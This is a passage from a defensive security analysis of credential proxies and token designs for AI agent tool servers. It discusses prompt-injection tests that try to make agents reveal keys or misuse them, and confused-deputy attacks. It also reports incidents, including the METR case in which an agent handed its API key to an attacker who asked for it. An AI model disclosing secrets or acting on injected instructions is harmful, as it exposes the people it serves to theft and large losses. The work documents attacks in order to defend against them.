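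Jin and colleagues also argue that a signing service is safe only with limits on forwarding, which are hard to enforce because the proxy has to track them across connections. Miller's account supports this. OpenSSH had to change the client, the server and `ssh-agent`, and an attacker on an approved intermediate machine can still forward the connection to other machines. If the proxy runs the command itself, it has the exact command and there is no connection to forward. Jin and colleagues accept the drawback that software built around a forwarded `ssh-agent` has to change.

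### The cost of narrow limits

CapSeal's checks added less than a quarter of a millisecond per call in the team's own benchmark, so speed is not much of an obstacle. Narrow limits mainly take up people's time, because someone has to find out which requests a tool server makes, and its documentation usually describes tools rather than requests. The operator can let the proxy record traffic for a while and turn the log into rules. Those rules will cover only what happened during that time, so rare operations will fail later. They will also allow the requests of any attacker who was already active, unless someone reads the log carefully.

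How narrow the rules can be also depends on the agent. Kim and colleagues distinguish agents whose sequence of actions is fixed by a developer from agents whose language model decides each step as it runs. An operator can list almost all the requests a fixed agent will make. No such list exists for a coding agent that composes its own API calls, and the narrowest practical rules may be limits on the method and repository.

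With some APIs, the proxy has little to check except the request body. A GraphQL client describes the data it wants in a query and sends it to a single address, normally with POST. GitHub offers a GraphQL API alongside the one in the running example. In the GraphQL API, reading issue 42 and merging a code change use the same host, method and path, so rules based on these can only allow every request or none.

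The proxy therefore has to parse the query. It can distinguish reads from changes fairly easily, because GraphQL marks changes as "mutations". Limiting access to one repository is harder. A single query can fetch data from several repositories. A mutation that adds a comment identifies the issue by an internal ID, so the proxy may have to query GitHub to find the issue's repository.

If the tool server always uses the same few queries, it is easier for the proxy to store their exact texts and let the caller fill in only the variables, such as the issue number. CapSeal's schema language could express this rule because it can restrict a field to a fixed list of values. The rule wouldn't work for an agent that writes its own queries.

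Narrow rules also block legitimate work on ordinary APIs. GitHub's links to further pages of results can identify a repository by number instead of by name. A rule that allows only paths beginning with `/repos/example-org/billing/` would then let a program read the first page of a list but block the second.

Hardware tokens show how bad this trade-off can get. *Attacking and fixing PKCS#11 security tokens* (2010) reports tests of 17 commercial devices that used the command set Clulow had criticised. Nine were vulnerable to attack, and the other eight had severely restricted functionality. The researchers found a secure configuration that needed no new cryptography and built it into a software simulator of a token. Better rules could therefore have avoided some of the loss, but none of the manufacturers of the tested devices seems to have found them.

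Operators are also more likely to hear about rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose, because people complain when a tool fails, but a loose rule causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. Policies will therefore tend to get looser over time unless someone regularly removes rules that no request has matched for months.

For a server that makes only a few calls, such as the issue reader, rules for methods and paths take perhaps an afternoon to write and block most of what the token could otherwise do. Schemas and approval are worth the extra effort mainly for requests that publish something or spend money. If the provider can issue a token that permits only those few calls, the operator should use one as well, because the provider's limits still apply when a request bypasses the proxy.

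## Do short-lived or sender-bound tokens make the proxy unnecessary?

A credential proxy hides a key from the tool server but doesn't limit what the key can do. The alternative is to let the tool server hold a token that is less useful if stolen, for instance because it expires within an hour or works only with a second secret. If a stolen token were useless, few operators would use a proxy.

Short-lived and sender-bound tokens work well against a thief who finds a copy in a log or backup and tries it from another machine. They do much less against an attacker with process control, who can use whatever the tool server can use. Each also depends on something longer-lived to obtain or activate it, which the operator has to keep somewhere too. Most tool servers still need the proxy, though these tokens are better credentials for it to hold.

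### Lifetimes and scopes

An organisation can register a GitHub App, an identity for a program instead of a person, and install it on chosen repositories. The program then requests installation access tokens, which expire after one hour.

A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who later finds an old copy in a log, backup or Git history. The short lifetime gives little protection against a thief who acts quickly. A token stolen at a random moment has half an hour left on average, which is plenty of time for a script to copy private repositories. Expiry also barely hinders an attacker inside the tool server, who can take each new token the server fetches.

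With ordinary OAuth logins, the program gets each new access token by presenting a refresh token, which usually lasts much longer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens and requires refresh token rotation for programs, such as desktop applications, that can't keep a secret of their own. Under rotation, each refresh token works once and the reply contains the next one. If a thief and the real program both use the same refresh token, the second attempt reveals the theft, but a thief who used it first has working access until then.

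Narrow scopes limit what both kinds of attacker can do. When a program requests an installation token, it can specify up to 500 repositories and a subset of the app's permissions. If it specifies neither, the token covers everything the app can access, so the limit holds against an attacker inside the server only if they can't request tokens themselves.

A token's scopes can also grow during a task. An MCP client can start with few scopes, and if a call needs more, the server refuses the call and lists the scopes required. According to the Model Context Protocol, the client should then request those along with all the scopes it requested earlier. The token gets broader as the work goes on, so stealing it later gives a thief more access.

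### Audience restriction and token exchange

A token's audience is the service it is meant for. Suppose one company login service issues tokens for a wiki, a payroll system and a tool server. If each service rejects tokens meant for the others, a thief who copies the wiki token can use it only at the wiki, and an attacker inside the tool server can't use the tokens users send there to access the payroll system. Both can still use the tokens at the service they were issued for. A GitHub token already works only at GitHub, so an audience restriction adds nothing when the task is reading issue 42.

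Audience restriction works only if both the issuer and the recipient implement it correctly. GitLab's *GHSA-p2fr-6hmx-4528* (2026) describes a flaw in a login package, `@better-auth/oauth-provider`, that let a client collect a token for a service the user had never approved, as long as that service was on the issuer's general list. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, call audience restriction "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments.

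OAuth token exchange, standardised as RFC 8693, builds on the same idea. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, describes it as swapping one token for another that records both the subject, on whose behalf the request is made, and the actor, who makes it. For a tool server, it could work like this:

1. The user's client sends the tool server a token meant for the tool server.
2. The tool server presents this token to the authorization server, proves its own identity and asks for access to an outside service.
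3. The authorization server checks whether this tool server may act for this user at that service.
4. It issues a new, usually short-lived token that works only there.

A thief who copies the new token can act as that user at that service until it expires. An attacker inside the tool server can do the same for every user who calls during the attack, but for other users only if the server has kept their tokens. This is an improvement on one shared key that opens every account. However, the tool server normally needs a secret to prove its identity in step 2, and the outside service has to accept tokens from that authorization server.

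Companies can arrange the second part through their own login service, which confirms the user's identity to both applications. MCP's enterprise-managed authorization extension supports this. According to Parecki (2026), who co-wrote the draft standard behind the extension, a beta programme was running in July in Claude and the login service Okta.

### Proof of possession

A sender-bound token, unlike a bearer token, works only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key. The OAuth standard for this in ordinary web requests is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession).

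The client creates a key pair and signs its request for a token. The authorization server ties the token to the public key. The client then attaches a new signed proof to each later request. The proof contains the request's method, its URL without the query string, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature and that the proof matches both the request and the token.

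A thief who copies only a DPoP-bound token can't use it without the private key. If the key sits in a file next to the token, the thief will probably copy both, and DPoP adds very little protection. The key has to be somewhere that lets code request signatures without reading the key, such as a security chip or another process.

Even then, an attacker inside the client can ask for signatures. Fett and colleagues discuss this for malicious code in a browser application, but they say there is probably no feasible defence at this level and leave it out of scope. The same reasoning applies to a hijacked tool server. The attacker can also collect proofs dated in the future and take them away with the token, to use after losing access to the server. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent value that the service chose. Without that precaution, the stolen proofs still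 stop working when the token expires, because each contains that token's hash. Short lifetimes and DPoP therefore work better together than either does alone.

With DPoP, a credential proxy needs the private key as well as the token, because it has to sign the proof itself, as with AWS's signatures. If the tool server signs a proof for a placeholder and the proxy then swaps in the real token, the token hash in the proof no longer matches and the service rejects the request.

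Mutual TLS gets a similar result with a client certificate. The authorization server ties the token to the certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection whose client has proved that it holds the certificate's private key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. An attacker inside the server can open connections while they are there, but can't stockpile proofs for later, because each TLS handshake requires a signature over fresh data from the service. NHIMG's *DPoP sender constrained tokens change the OAuth theft model* recommends mutual TLS for connections between servers whose operator controls the certificates.

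### Workload identity

The methods so far require the tool server to prove its identity, usually with another stored secret. Workload identity replaces that secret with a check of the running process. In SPIFFE, the best-known standard, a program requests an identity document from a local service, usually SPIRE. The service checks properties of the process, such as its user account or container image, and issues a short-lived certificate or signed token.

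A thief who copies a SPIFFE identity document in signed-token form can use it until it expires, while the certificate form is useless without its private key. Malicious code inside an approved process passes SPIFFE's inspection and gets new identity documents whenever it asks. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, rate SPIFFE as the most mature option for authentication, but note that it proves only that a trusted process is at the other end and does not guarantee what that process will do next.

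SPIFFE also helps only where the recipient accepts its documents. Cloud services and internal systems can often accept them, and Otsuka and colleagues report that HashiCorp's secrets store, Vault, has supported SPIFFE logins since version 1.21. A credential proxy on another machine could accept them too, which is safer than identifying callers by a fixed password.

### Incoming tokens and outgoing keys

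A remote tool server handles two credentials that people often confuse. The user's client sends the incoming token, which authorizes it to call the tools. The tool server presents the outgoing credential to GitHub. A stdio server has only the outgoing credential.

It may seem wasteful to have both. If the user's client sent a GitHub token, the tool server could forward it and store no key of its own. This is token passthrough, and MCP forbids it. Model Context Protocol gives several reasons, which are easiest to see in the GitHub example:

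- A server that accepts tokens meant for GitHub has given up the check that keeps one service's tokens from working at another. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one of them can use it at the rest.
- The tool server may be unable to read GitHub's token and so can't tell its clients apart. Its own limits and logs then become unreliable.
- GitHub's log may show the request as coming from somebody other than the tool server that sent it.
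- Someone with a stolen GitHub token could send it through the tool server and use the server as a relay.

Under the July 2026 revision of the specification, the server may instead act as an OAuth client of the outside service, but it must use a separate token issued by that service's own authorization server (Model Context Protocol).

The ban on passthrough leaves the server with a credential worth stealing. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, the blogger peteski22 (2025) complained that the specification in force in November 2025 banned passthrough without offering a standard way to log in to outside services, and blamed this for the static keys in the official servers for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe. The three servers' configurations do use static keys, but they pass them in environment variables or on the command line, as local servers do. The complaint fits remote servers better, because a local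 server using stdio receives no token that it could pass through, so the ban can't be the reason for its static key.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

Most of the changes to authorization concern the incoming side, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the main ones. Before redeeming a login code, clients must now check which authorization server sent the response, if the response names one. This prevents a malicious authorization server from tricking a client into handing over a code issued by an honest one. Clients must also store their credentials separately for each authorization server and never reuse them with another.

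The revision deprecates dynamic client registration, in which an unknown program registers itself with an authorization server on first contact. Under the replacement, the program publishes a description of itself at a web address it controls. The change was justified, since Zhou and colleagues found at least one login flaw in each of the 119 servers they tested, and flaws in dynamic registration in 96.6% of them. To exploit one kind of flaw, an attacker registers an application whose login codes go to the attacker's own address, then persuades a user to approve it. The researchers tested only servers that offered dynamic registration, so the 96.6% figure does not cover servers without it.

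Clients still send their tokens in an `Authorization: Bearer` header, so under the core specification anyone who steals a token can use it. The specification requires servers to store tokens securely, but it doesn't require them to keep outgoing credentials in a separate process. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* calls the changes worthwhile but notes that agent identity, delegation and audit are still outside the specification. Tigera sells security products, but the text of the specification supports this point.

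### The October 2026 advisory

On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five security advisories for its official TypeScript development kit. One of them, CVE-2026-111771, concerns the audience check. The kit did not verify that an incoming token was meant for the server that received it (Cornelißen, 2026, *MCP-SDK*). If a company's authorization server issued tokens for several services, a valid token for any of them could be used to access the tool server. The flaw affects servers reached over HTTP and is rated medium severity.

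The specification made this check mandatory in June 2025, but for about 16 months afterwards the official kit left it to each developer's own code. The fixed versions, 1.32.0 of the older package and 2.3.0 of the newer one, include the check but leave it off by default. To turn it on, a developer has to set the expected audience and change the function that verifies tokens so that it also returns each token's audience. If they make only the first change, the server rejects every request, which is hard to miss, whereas a server with the check off appears to work perfectly.

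A credential proxy would not have helped against this flaw, because the tool server accepts the wrong caller and then makes an ordinary request to GitHub. The proxy adds the real token to that request.

Another of the five advisories is a better argument for the proxy. When a server redirected a client to a different domain, the client sent its headers there, including any API key. With some redirects it also sent the request body, which could contain a refresh token and the client secret. Short-lived access tokens don't protect those longer-lived secrets. If the client had held only placeholders, the other domain would have received no usable credentials.

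### The Agent Authenticator

In a paper dated November 2026, Ganesan proposes combining most of these methods. The design is based on the passkey, a login key that stays on a person's phone or computer and signs only for the website it belongs to. Passkeys need a human gesture each time, so an agent can't use them alone. The proposed Agent Authenticator, a separate background program, would do the passkey's job for agents.

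It creates a key pair for each agent and each service in secure hardware, such as a laptop's security chip, so that the private key can't be copied out. A person then signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.

When the agent requests an action, the service sends a challenge. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the challenge together with the action, the service's identity and a counter that must always increase. The program that launched the agent takes the service's identity from the actual network connection, so a misled model can't choose it. If the signature and mandate are valid, the service issues a short-lived access token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

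For the riskier actions, the authenticator first sends a summary to the person's phone. The person's signature is valid only for that action.

Ganesan has not built a full version, and nobody has measured its speed or how people cope with the approvals. His security analysis is informal. Based on his own reading of the incident reports, he judges that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two.

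Some of Ganesan's judgments depend on a carefully written mandate. He counts the theft from private GitHub repositories as contained because the mandate would name the permitted repositories. A mandate that named both `billing` and `payroll` would still allow salaries to leak through a comment, unless the comment needed approval. The authenticator signs only for processes it launched and their descendants. That keeps out other malware on the laptop, but a malicious dependency in a tool server that the agent's software started would pass this check. Ganesan acknowledges that an administrator can also defeat it.

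The design is essentially a credential proxy with a better kind of key, since a separate process holds the keys and checks each request before using them. For services that don't support the scheme, Ganesan proposes that the authenticator obtain ordinary tokens through a broker and keep them from the model.

### Why operators need both

The simplest reason the proxy is still needed is that operators can't choose which credentials outside services issue. Static keys were far more common than OAuth in Skverer's survey, and some services, such as FRED, require a static key. The operator can replace such a key now and then, but hiding it is the only strong protection available.

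Short-lived tokens still depend on a long-lived secret. To get an installation token from GitHub, a program has to present a statement signed with the app's private key. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the instructions for *actions/create-github-app-token*, a tool that fetches these tokens, tells users to store that key as a separate secret. The key doesn't expire, and whoever has it can request tokens with all the app's permissions for every repository where the app is installed. An operator who replaces a personal access token with a GitHub App but gives the tool server the private key may make a theft more damaging. The tokens' one-hour lifetime helps only if the key is kept off the tool server.

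### A combined design for the GitHub example

The assistant needs to read issues in `billing` and `payroll` and to comment in `billing`. The operator registers a GitHub App with permission to read and write issues, installs it on those two repositories and gives its private key to the credential proxy. The proxy signs a statement with the key and requests a token for reading:

```
POST /app/installations/1234/access_tokens
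Authorization: Bearer statement-signed-with-the-apps-key

{"repositories": ["billing", "payroll"],
 "permissions": {"issues": "read"}}
```

It requests a second token for commenting, with a different body:

```
{"repositories": ["billing"],
 "permissions": {"issues": "write"}}
```

Two tokens are necessary because the permissions in a request apply to every repository it names. A single token that allowed comments in `billing` would also allow changes to issues in `payroll`. The proxy renews both shortly before they expire, which adds two requests an hour.

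The tool server still holds only a placeholder. When it fetches issue 42, the proxy checks the request against its policy and attaches the reading token. When it posts a comment, the proxy attaches the other token. If the tool server runs on a different machine, it can identify itself to the proxy with a SPIFFE certificate.

Each part now limits the harm from mistakes in another. If a badly written proxy rule allows a request to add a deploy key, GitHub refuses it because neither token includes permission to administer a repository. If the reading token leaks through a log, a thief can use it for at most an hour, and only to read issues in two repositories. The writing token also allows closing and editing issues, which the task doesn't require, so the proxy's policy has to block those actions.

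One disadvantage of this design is that an installation token, unlike a personal token, belongs to the app and gives the same access whoever is asking. If several developers share the tool server, one who has no access to `payroll` could read its issues through the assistant. The proxy can't prevent this if the web request it receives doesn't include the user's name. Either the tool server has to check the incoming token, identify its user and refuse the call if that user lacks access, or the operator has to run a separate server, with its own app, for the people who may see `payroll`.

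## How much damage does isolation prevent?

Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything an attacker can reach or do after taking over one component. For a tool server, much of the blast radius comes from the keys it can use. The size of the blast radius depends on what the attacker can do with a key, how fast, from where, and for how long.

Isolation limits where an attacker can use a credential and for how long. If the proxy accepts requests only from the hijacked tool server, the attacker has to send every request from that server and loses access when the operator shuts it down.

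Isolation doesn't change the key's permissions or the number of calls per hour that the outside service accepts. To limit those, the operator needs policy, such as rules and caps in the proxy or narrower permissions from the provider.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker breaks into a tool server and controls it for 6 hours, until the operator notices and shuts it down. If the attacker copied the key on arrival, it keeps working until the operator revokes it, 21 days (504 hours) after the break-in. The outside service accepts 5,000 calls an hour, and the attacker uses all of them. The number of calls is the hourly rate multiplied by the hours of access:

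| Situation | Calls per hour | Hours of access | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied key | 5,000 | 504 | 2,520,000 |
| Isolated key | 5,000 | 6 | 30,000 |
| Isolated key, capped by the proxy | 60 | 6 | 360 |

Isolation reduces the time from 504 hours to 6, which divides the total number of calls by 84. The cap, which is a policy rather than part of isolation, reduces the rate from 5,000 calls an hour to 60, which divides the remaining total by about 83. Together they divide the total by 7,000. The two factors are nearly equal only because of the numbers chosen.

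The factors are a fairer comparison than the number of calls removed because they don't depend on which measure comes first. Isolation removes far more calls than the cap (2,490,000 against 29,640) because it comes first in the table. If the outside service itself enforced a cap of 60 calls an hour, a copied key would allow 30,240 calls in 21 days, about as many as an isolated key without a cap.

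Without isolation, though, a cap in the proxy leaves the total at 2,520,000, because an attacker with a copied key calls the service directly and the proxy never counts those calls.

The factor of 84 also depends on how quickly the operator notices each problem. If the attacker stays in the server for the full 21 days, an isolated key allows as many calls as a copied one. If the server holds a one-hour token instead of a permanent key, a copy taken just before the shutdown works for at most one more hour. The attacker then gets at most 7 hours and 35,000 calls, compared with 30,000 calls under isolation. Isolation therefore prevents at most a seventh of the calls, provided the attacker can't reach the long-lived secret that produces the tokens.

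### From calls to damage

Fewer calls don't always mean less damage. Suppose the company in the example has 20,000 issues, and the attacker needs one call to read each. At 5,000 calls an hour, reading them all takes four hours, so the attacker gets every issue whether or not the key is isolated. Isolation alone would only keep the attacker from reading issues filed over the following three weeks. With the cap, the attacker gets 360 issues, or 1.8%.

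Services that charge for use are different, because every extra call costs money. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports a small Mexican company's claim that someone with its Google Cloud key ran up a bill of about $82,000 in roughly two days. The company normally spent about $180 a month. At the thief's rate of about $1,700 an hour, six hours of access would still have cost around $10,000. Isolation without a spending cap would have greatly reduced the loss, but the bill would still have been serious for a company of that size.

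An attacker can do some damage with a single call, such as adding a deploy key to a repository or deleting the repository. Only a rule that refuses the request or a token that lacks the necessary permission will prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to make calls quickly or keep access for long.

Isolation therefore helps most where harm builds up over days, as with metered services or a mailbox that keeps receiving new messages, and least where the attacker can finish within an hour.

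### CapSeal's tests

Two teams whose designs came up earlier have tested their own credential proxies, and both mainly checked whether the key leaks. Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal, the local program that grants temporary permissions, with two baseline systems that gave the agent the secret directly. They ran three scenarios for web requests and the same three for SSH. One was a legitimate request. In another, a prompt tried to make the agent reveal the secret. In the third, a prompt tried to make it use the secret outside its permitted scope, for example at another host. These are the results as shares of all runs:

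| Outcome | Web requests, both baselines | Web requests, CapSeal | SSH, both baselines | SSH, CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret leaked into output the agent could see | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Use outside the scope succeeded | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate request succeeded | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

CapSeal did better than the baseline only in protecting the API key for web requests, which leaked in every baseline run and in no CapSeal run. This result can't be used to estimate how often real agents leak keys, because the team used fixed prompts and scripted drivers, and a script that prints the key once will print it every time. The zero for CapSeal was also expected from the design, since an agent can't print a key it doesn't have. The test confirms that the software works as designed, including that no key came back to the agent in a reply.

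The team gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.037 for the rate of unauthorised use, which corresponds to about 100 runs with none. But the interval assumes that the runs are independent, and 100 repetitions of one script are closer to a single observation.

The attempts at unauthorised use failed in every system, including the two that had given the agent the secret, so this part of the test shows no benefit from CapSeal. This is unfortunate because CapSeal's limits on hosts, paths and commands are the most ambitious part of its design, and the part that would reduce the damage from an attacker who stays inside the scope of an isolated key. The limits may well work, but showing that would require an attack that succeeds against the baselines.

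The delay CapSeal adds is easier to judge. It raised the median time for a web request from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds, and added 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command that otherwise took about 7.5 milliseconds. The team measured 500 requests of each kind, all to targets on the same machine, and left out the time SSH needs to set up a connection and log in. A request to a real service usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so few users would notice the difference. A proxy would add more delay if it ran on another machine or had to intercept TLS.

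CapSeal was also faster than two other designs for restraining agents, CaMeL and ClawKeeper, which added 0.232 and 0.736 milliseconds to a web request. But Jin and colleagues tested simplified versions of both, rebuilt from public descriptions, so the ranking is weak evidence about the originals.

All the attacks in these tests came through prompts, which corresponds to text control. None of the scenarios had hostile code searching for the key from inside the agent's process, although isolation matters most against this kind of attacker. The team also excludes attackers with administrator rights from its threat model.

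### Corvic's tests

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI ran 16 checks that come closer to testing process control, because the test code ran inside the sandbox and looked for the key there. All 16 passed, but so few checks, chosen by a vendor for its own product, can't show how often the proxy would withstand an attack.

The misconfigured connection to FRED leaked nothing, which is how a proxy should fail. But an operator whose tool has stopped working may be tempted to give the tool server the real key "for now", and no test of the proxy would detect that.

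Kenney and colleagues list what they did not test:

- chains of redirects, in which a service sends the caller on to other addresses;
- DNS rebinding, in which the network address behind a hostname changes after the proxy has checked it;
- the capture of new tokens when an OAuth login is refreshed;
- MCP session state and tools that work through a browser;
- an attacker who has taken over the service that is supposed to receive the key.

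Redirects are the most worrying omission, because the redirect flaw in the official TypeScript development kit became known only a few weeks later. The last item also matters, because origin binding offers no protection if the attacker controls the configured service.

The team also estimated how much its product reduces eight threats. It scored each threat by rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. The score for finding a credential in the running program fell from 20 to 4, and the score for reusing a stolen long-lived token fell from 20 to 8. The score for a connection with more permissions than it needs fell only from 20 to 15, a single step on one of the two scales. The score for indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12.

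These ratings are the opinions of people who work for the vendor, and multiplying two of them doesn't produce a measurement. Still, a vendor has little reason to understate how well its product works, so the 15 is believable. It also agrees with the invented example, in which isolation didn't change the key's permissions. Kenney and colleagues suggest running a standard prompt injection benchmark against a system with the proxy, to measure the remaining risk instead of guessing it.

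Neither team tested how much harm an attacker could do through the proxy by staying in a server for hours before losing access. They also didn't measure how long operators take to notice an intruder or revoke a key. The healthcare fleet provides no data on this because its sidecars were still only planned. For now, the best evidence about timing comes from incidents in which attackers did obtain the credentials.

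### The theft at METR

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lost an API key to an attacker in March 2026. A researcher was running agents on a personal machine rented from Amazon (METR, 2026). The machine held the key, which was for METR's account with a model developer. The researcher had put the machine on the public internet behind a Google login. But an AI had written most of the app, and a flaw silently switched the login off, leaving the app open to anyone for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching records of newly registered websites for words related to agents and language models.

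The attacker asked an agent for its key, and the agent revealed it. They also added their own SSH key so they could return to the machine. Over three weeks, they used the stolen key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits. The developer had given METR these credits for free, so METR did not lose that much money.

Nobody noticed at first because large bills for model use and odd error messages about rate limits were normal at METR. The free credits also had no natural ceiling on spending, and at the time there was no way to set a limit on a key of this kind.

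METR does not discuss credential proxies, so the rest of this comparison is inference. If the machine had held only a placeholder, the agent would have had no key to reveal. But the proxy would have had to run on another machine, in case the attacker's SSH access came with administrator rights.

Even then, the attacker could have kept sending requests through the proxy from the researcher's machine. METR stopped that machine only after noticing and tracing the extra usage. The report does not say whether the attacker's SSH access lasted that long, but nothing in it suggests that anyone removed it earlier. In the worst case, isolation alone would not have shortened the theft.

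Isolation would probably have made the theft easier to notice. All the requests would have passed through one proxy under the name of one researcher's machine, where spending that averaged about $1,200 an hour would have been much more conspicuous than in the total for a shared account. The proxy could also have logged, by caller, the requests that the developer refused because of rate limits, which METR's dashboard did not show to all users.

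A spending cap would have reduced the loss the most. The developer offered no limit for this key, but a proxy can enforce one itself. With a cap of, say, $500 a day for a personal experiment, three weeks of undetected misuse would have cost at most $10,500, less than 2% of the actual amount. The cap would have worked only with isolation, as in the invented example.

This assumes that the researcher would have used the proxy. The key was on a personal machine outside METR's own systems, and researchers who can get a raw key will sometimes put it wherever is convenient. METR has since tightened its rules and now requires a security review before researchers put applications online. A proxy would help enforce such rules only if researchers never received the raw key.

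The stolen key worked only for public models, which limited the damage. METR keeps the keys for unreleased models and models without safeguards behind separate barriers, and the researcher had no access to those keys. METR found no sign that the attacker reached anything beyond the stolen key.

### The break-in at Mittwald

Mittwald, a German web host, offered its customers an MCP server that connected their AI assistants to mStudio, the control panel for their websites. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) summarises the company's own report on how an attacker got in:

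- **21 October 2026:** The attacker tests a flaw in the MCP server for the first time.
- **From 23 October:** They behave like an ordinary customer, set up test accounts and try simple injection attacks.
- **27 October:** They register another account and exploit the flaw a few minutes later.
- **4 November:** Mittwald notices unusual behaviour, blocks the attacker's first account and switches the MCP server off.
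- **5 November:** It blocks the affected projects and shuts down mStudio logins and SSH access.

Mittwald counted 56 compromised customer projects. The attacker had read session tokens, which a service issues after a login so that the user doesn't have to log in again. According to the company's FAQ, as summarised in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), the attacker got no passwords. The attacker hardly needed passwords, because each token gave access to mStudio with all of the customer's rights.

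Those rights were broad. Mittwald's *How-To Playbooks* for the MCP server cover deploying applications, scheduling tasks, setting up mailboxes, changing domain settings, inviting members and creating API tokens. Several of these actions can give an attacker access that outlasts the stolen token, so revoking the tokens was not enough. Mittwald also blocked API keys as a precaution and told affected customers to look for SSH users they had not created and to replace any passwords for databases, email accounts and outside services stored in their projects. For an attack like this, the calculation in the invented example would understate the damage if it stopped when the operator revoked the key.

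A credential proxy for outgoing keys would probably not have prevented this theft. The session tokens were incoming credentials, which reached the server when customers connected their assistants. The server needed them to know whose account it was working on. This too is inference, because Mittwald had not published its promised technical report by 13 November. Martin (2026) notes in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that it was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library.

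Moving part of the login into another process does not protect the tokens if both processes can read them. The README for Mittwald's MCP server, as copied in the Glama directory, describes a separate component that handles OAuth logins and shares a session store with the server. If the breached version worked this way, an attacker inside the server could have read whatever the store held.

Mittwald could have extended isolation to its customers' tokens. A component in front of the server would accept each token, keep it and give the server a reference that worked only on Mittwald's internal network. When the server needed to do something in mStudio, a proxy behind the server would exchange the reference for the real token. An attacker in the server could still have used the references of any customers whose sessions they could see, but could not have stolen the tokens themselves.

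That would have saved very little time in this case, because Mittwald dealt with the stolen tokens almost immediately after finding the intruder. The attacker was in the server from 27 October until 4 November, and Mittwald shut down mStudio logins the next day.

Narrower tokens would have helped more. KIberblick advises customers of similar services to check whether they can limit a token to certain projects or to read-only access. A read-only token for one project would have exposed that project's data, but the attacker could not have used it to create an SSH user or access the customer's other projects.

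### Removing the intruder sooner

In the invented example, the operator finds the intruder after 6 hours and the stolen key after 21 days. At Mittwald the two periods were about the same length, and at METR they may have been. Two incidents are too few to show what is typical, but they are a good reason to distrust any estimate that assumes a large gap between them.

An operator can create such a gap on purpose by running the tool server in a container and replacing it with a fresh copy every few hours. An attacker who got in through a one-time opportunity, such as a prompt injection that led to a command, loses control of the server at the next replacement. If the key was isolated, this ends their access even if nobody has noticed the break-in. Replacement achieves little if the attacker has copied the key, because they no longer need the server.

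Regular replacement is less useful against an attacker who can break in again at will. The Mittwald attacker exploited the flaw within minutes of registering an account, and Martin reports that some of the later steps were only seconds apart in the company's logs. (Mittwald takes this as a sign of AI tools, though ordinary scripts are just as fast.) Such an attacker could return after every replacement until somebody fixed the flaw. A malicious dependency requires no new break-in, because it is part of the fresh copy.

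## What can an attacker still do through the proxy?

The proxy uses its key for anyone who can get an acceptable request to it. Hostile code in the tool server can send such requests directly, and an attacker who controls only text can try to get the model to trigger them.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), after an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it with debugging output. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

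Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory, and it couldn't specify which one to use for a given file. The engineers added a system call to choose between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so couldn't give one to the compiler.

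When a tool server names a resource, the credential proxy supplies the authority to access it. If a request for issue 7 in `payroll` arrives, the proxy can verify that it came from the right tool server and that the policy permits it. But the request doesn't show whether the model wanted that issue because the developer asked about it or because a stranger planted the instruction in a public issue.

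CapSeal's handles follow Hardy's remedy, since each one both identifies a target and grants access to it. They work well if the developer or a fixed program chooses the target, but in most agents the model chooses it after reading the developer's request and the stranger's text in the same context. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. They related it to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input doesn't influence trusted actions. That standard is hard to meet for an agent whose job is to read public issues and act on them.

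*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, lists the confused deputy and token theft as separate threats. It describes the confused deputy this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Isolation defends against token theft.

### Using stored keys in n8n

n8n, an open-source platform for automating work between online services, stores its users' keys for databases, code repositories and AI services. It encrypts the keys and decrypts each one when a workflow needs it. Its API can list the keys' names and types but doesn't return their values. Someone with a sufficiently privileged n8n API token can therefore use the keys without having a copy of them, much as a tool server does through a credential proxy.

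In an August 2026 article in The Hacker News, GitGuardian's researchers reported finding 4,576 leaked n8n tokens in public GitHub commits, along with the addresses of 1,255 instances. Of the 896 instances they could reach, 321 (36%) accepted at least one leaked token.

The 36% is weak evidence about n8n users in general, because the sample contains only instances whose tokens somebody had published. Smith adds in *Leaked n8n API Tokens Exposed 321 Live Instances* that an accepted token doesn't prove that anyone misused it. GitGuardian's researchers sent only read-only requests to these instances and tried their attacks on their own installation.

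On that installation, an attacker could create a workflow that referred to a stored credential and have n8n use that credential, without exploiting any software flaw. The attacker would need a token belonging to a user who is allowed to create and run workflows. Many of the leaked tokens seemed to belong to owners or administrators, who have that permission.

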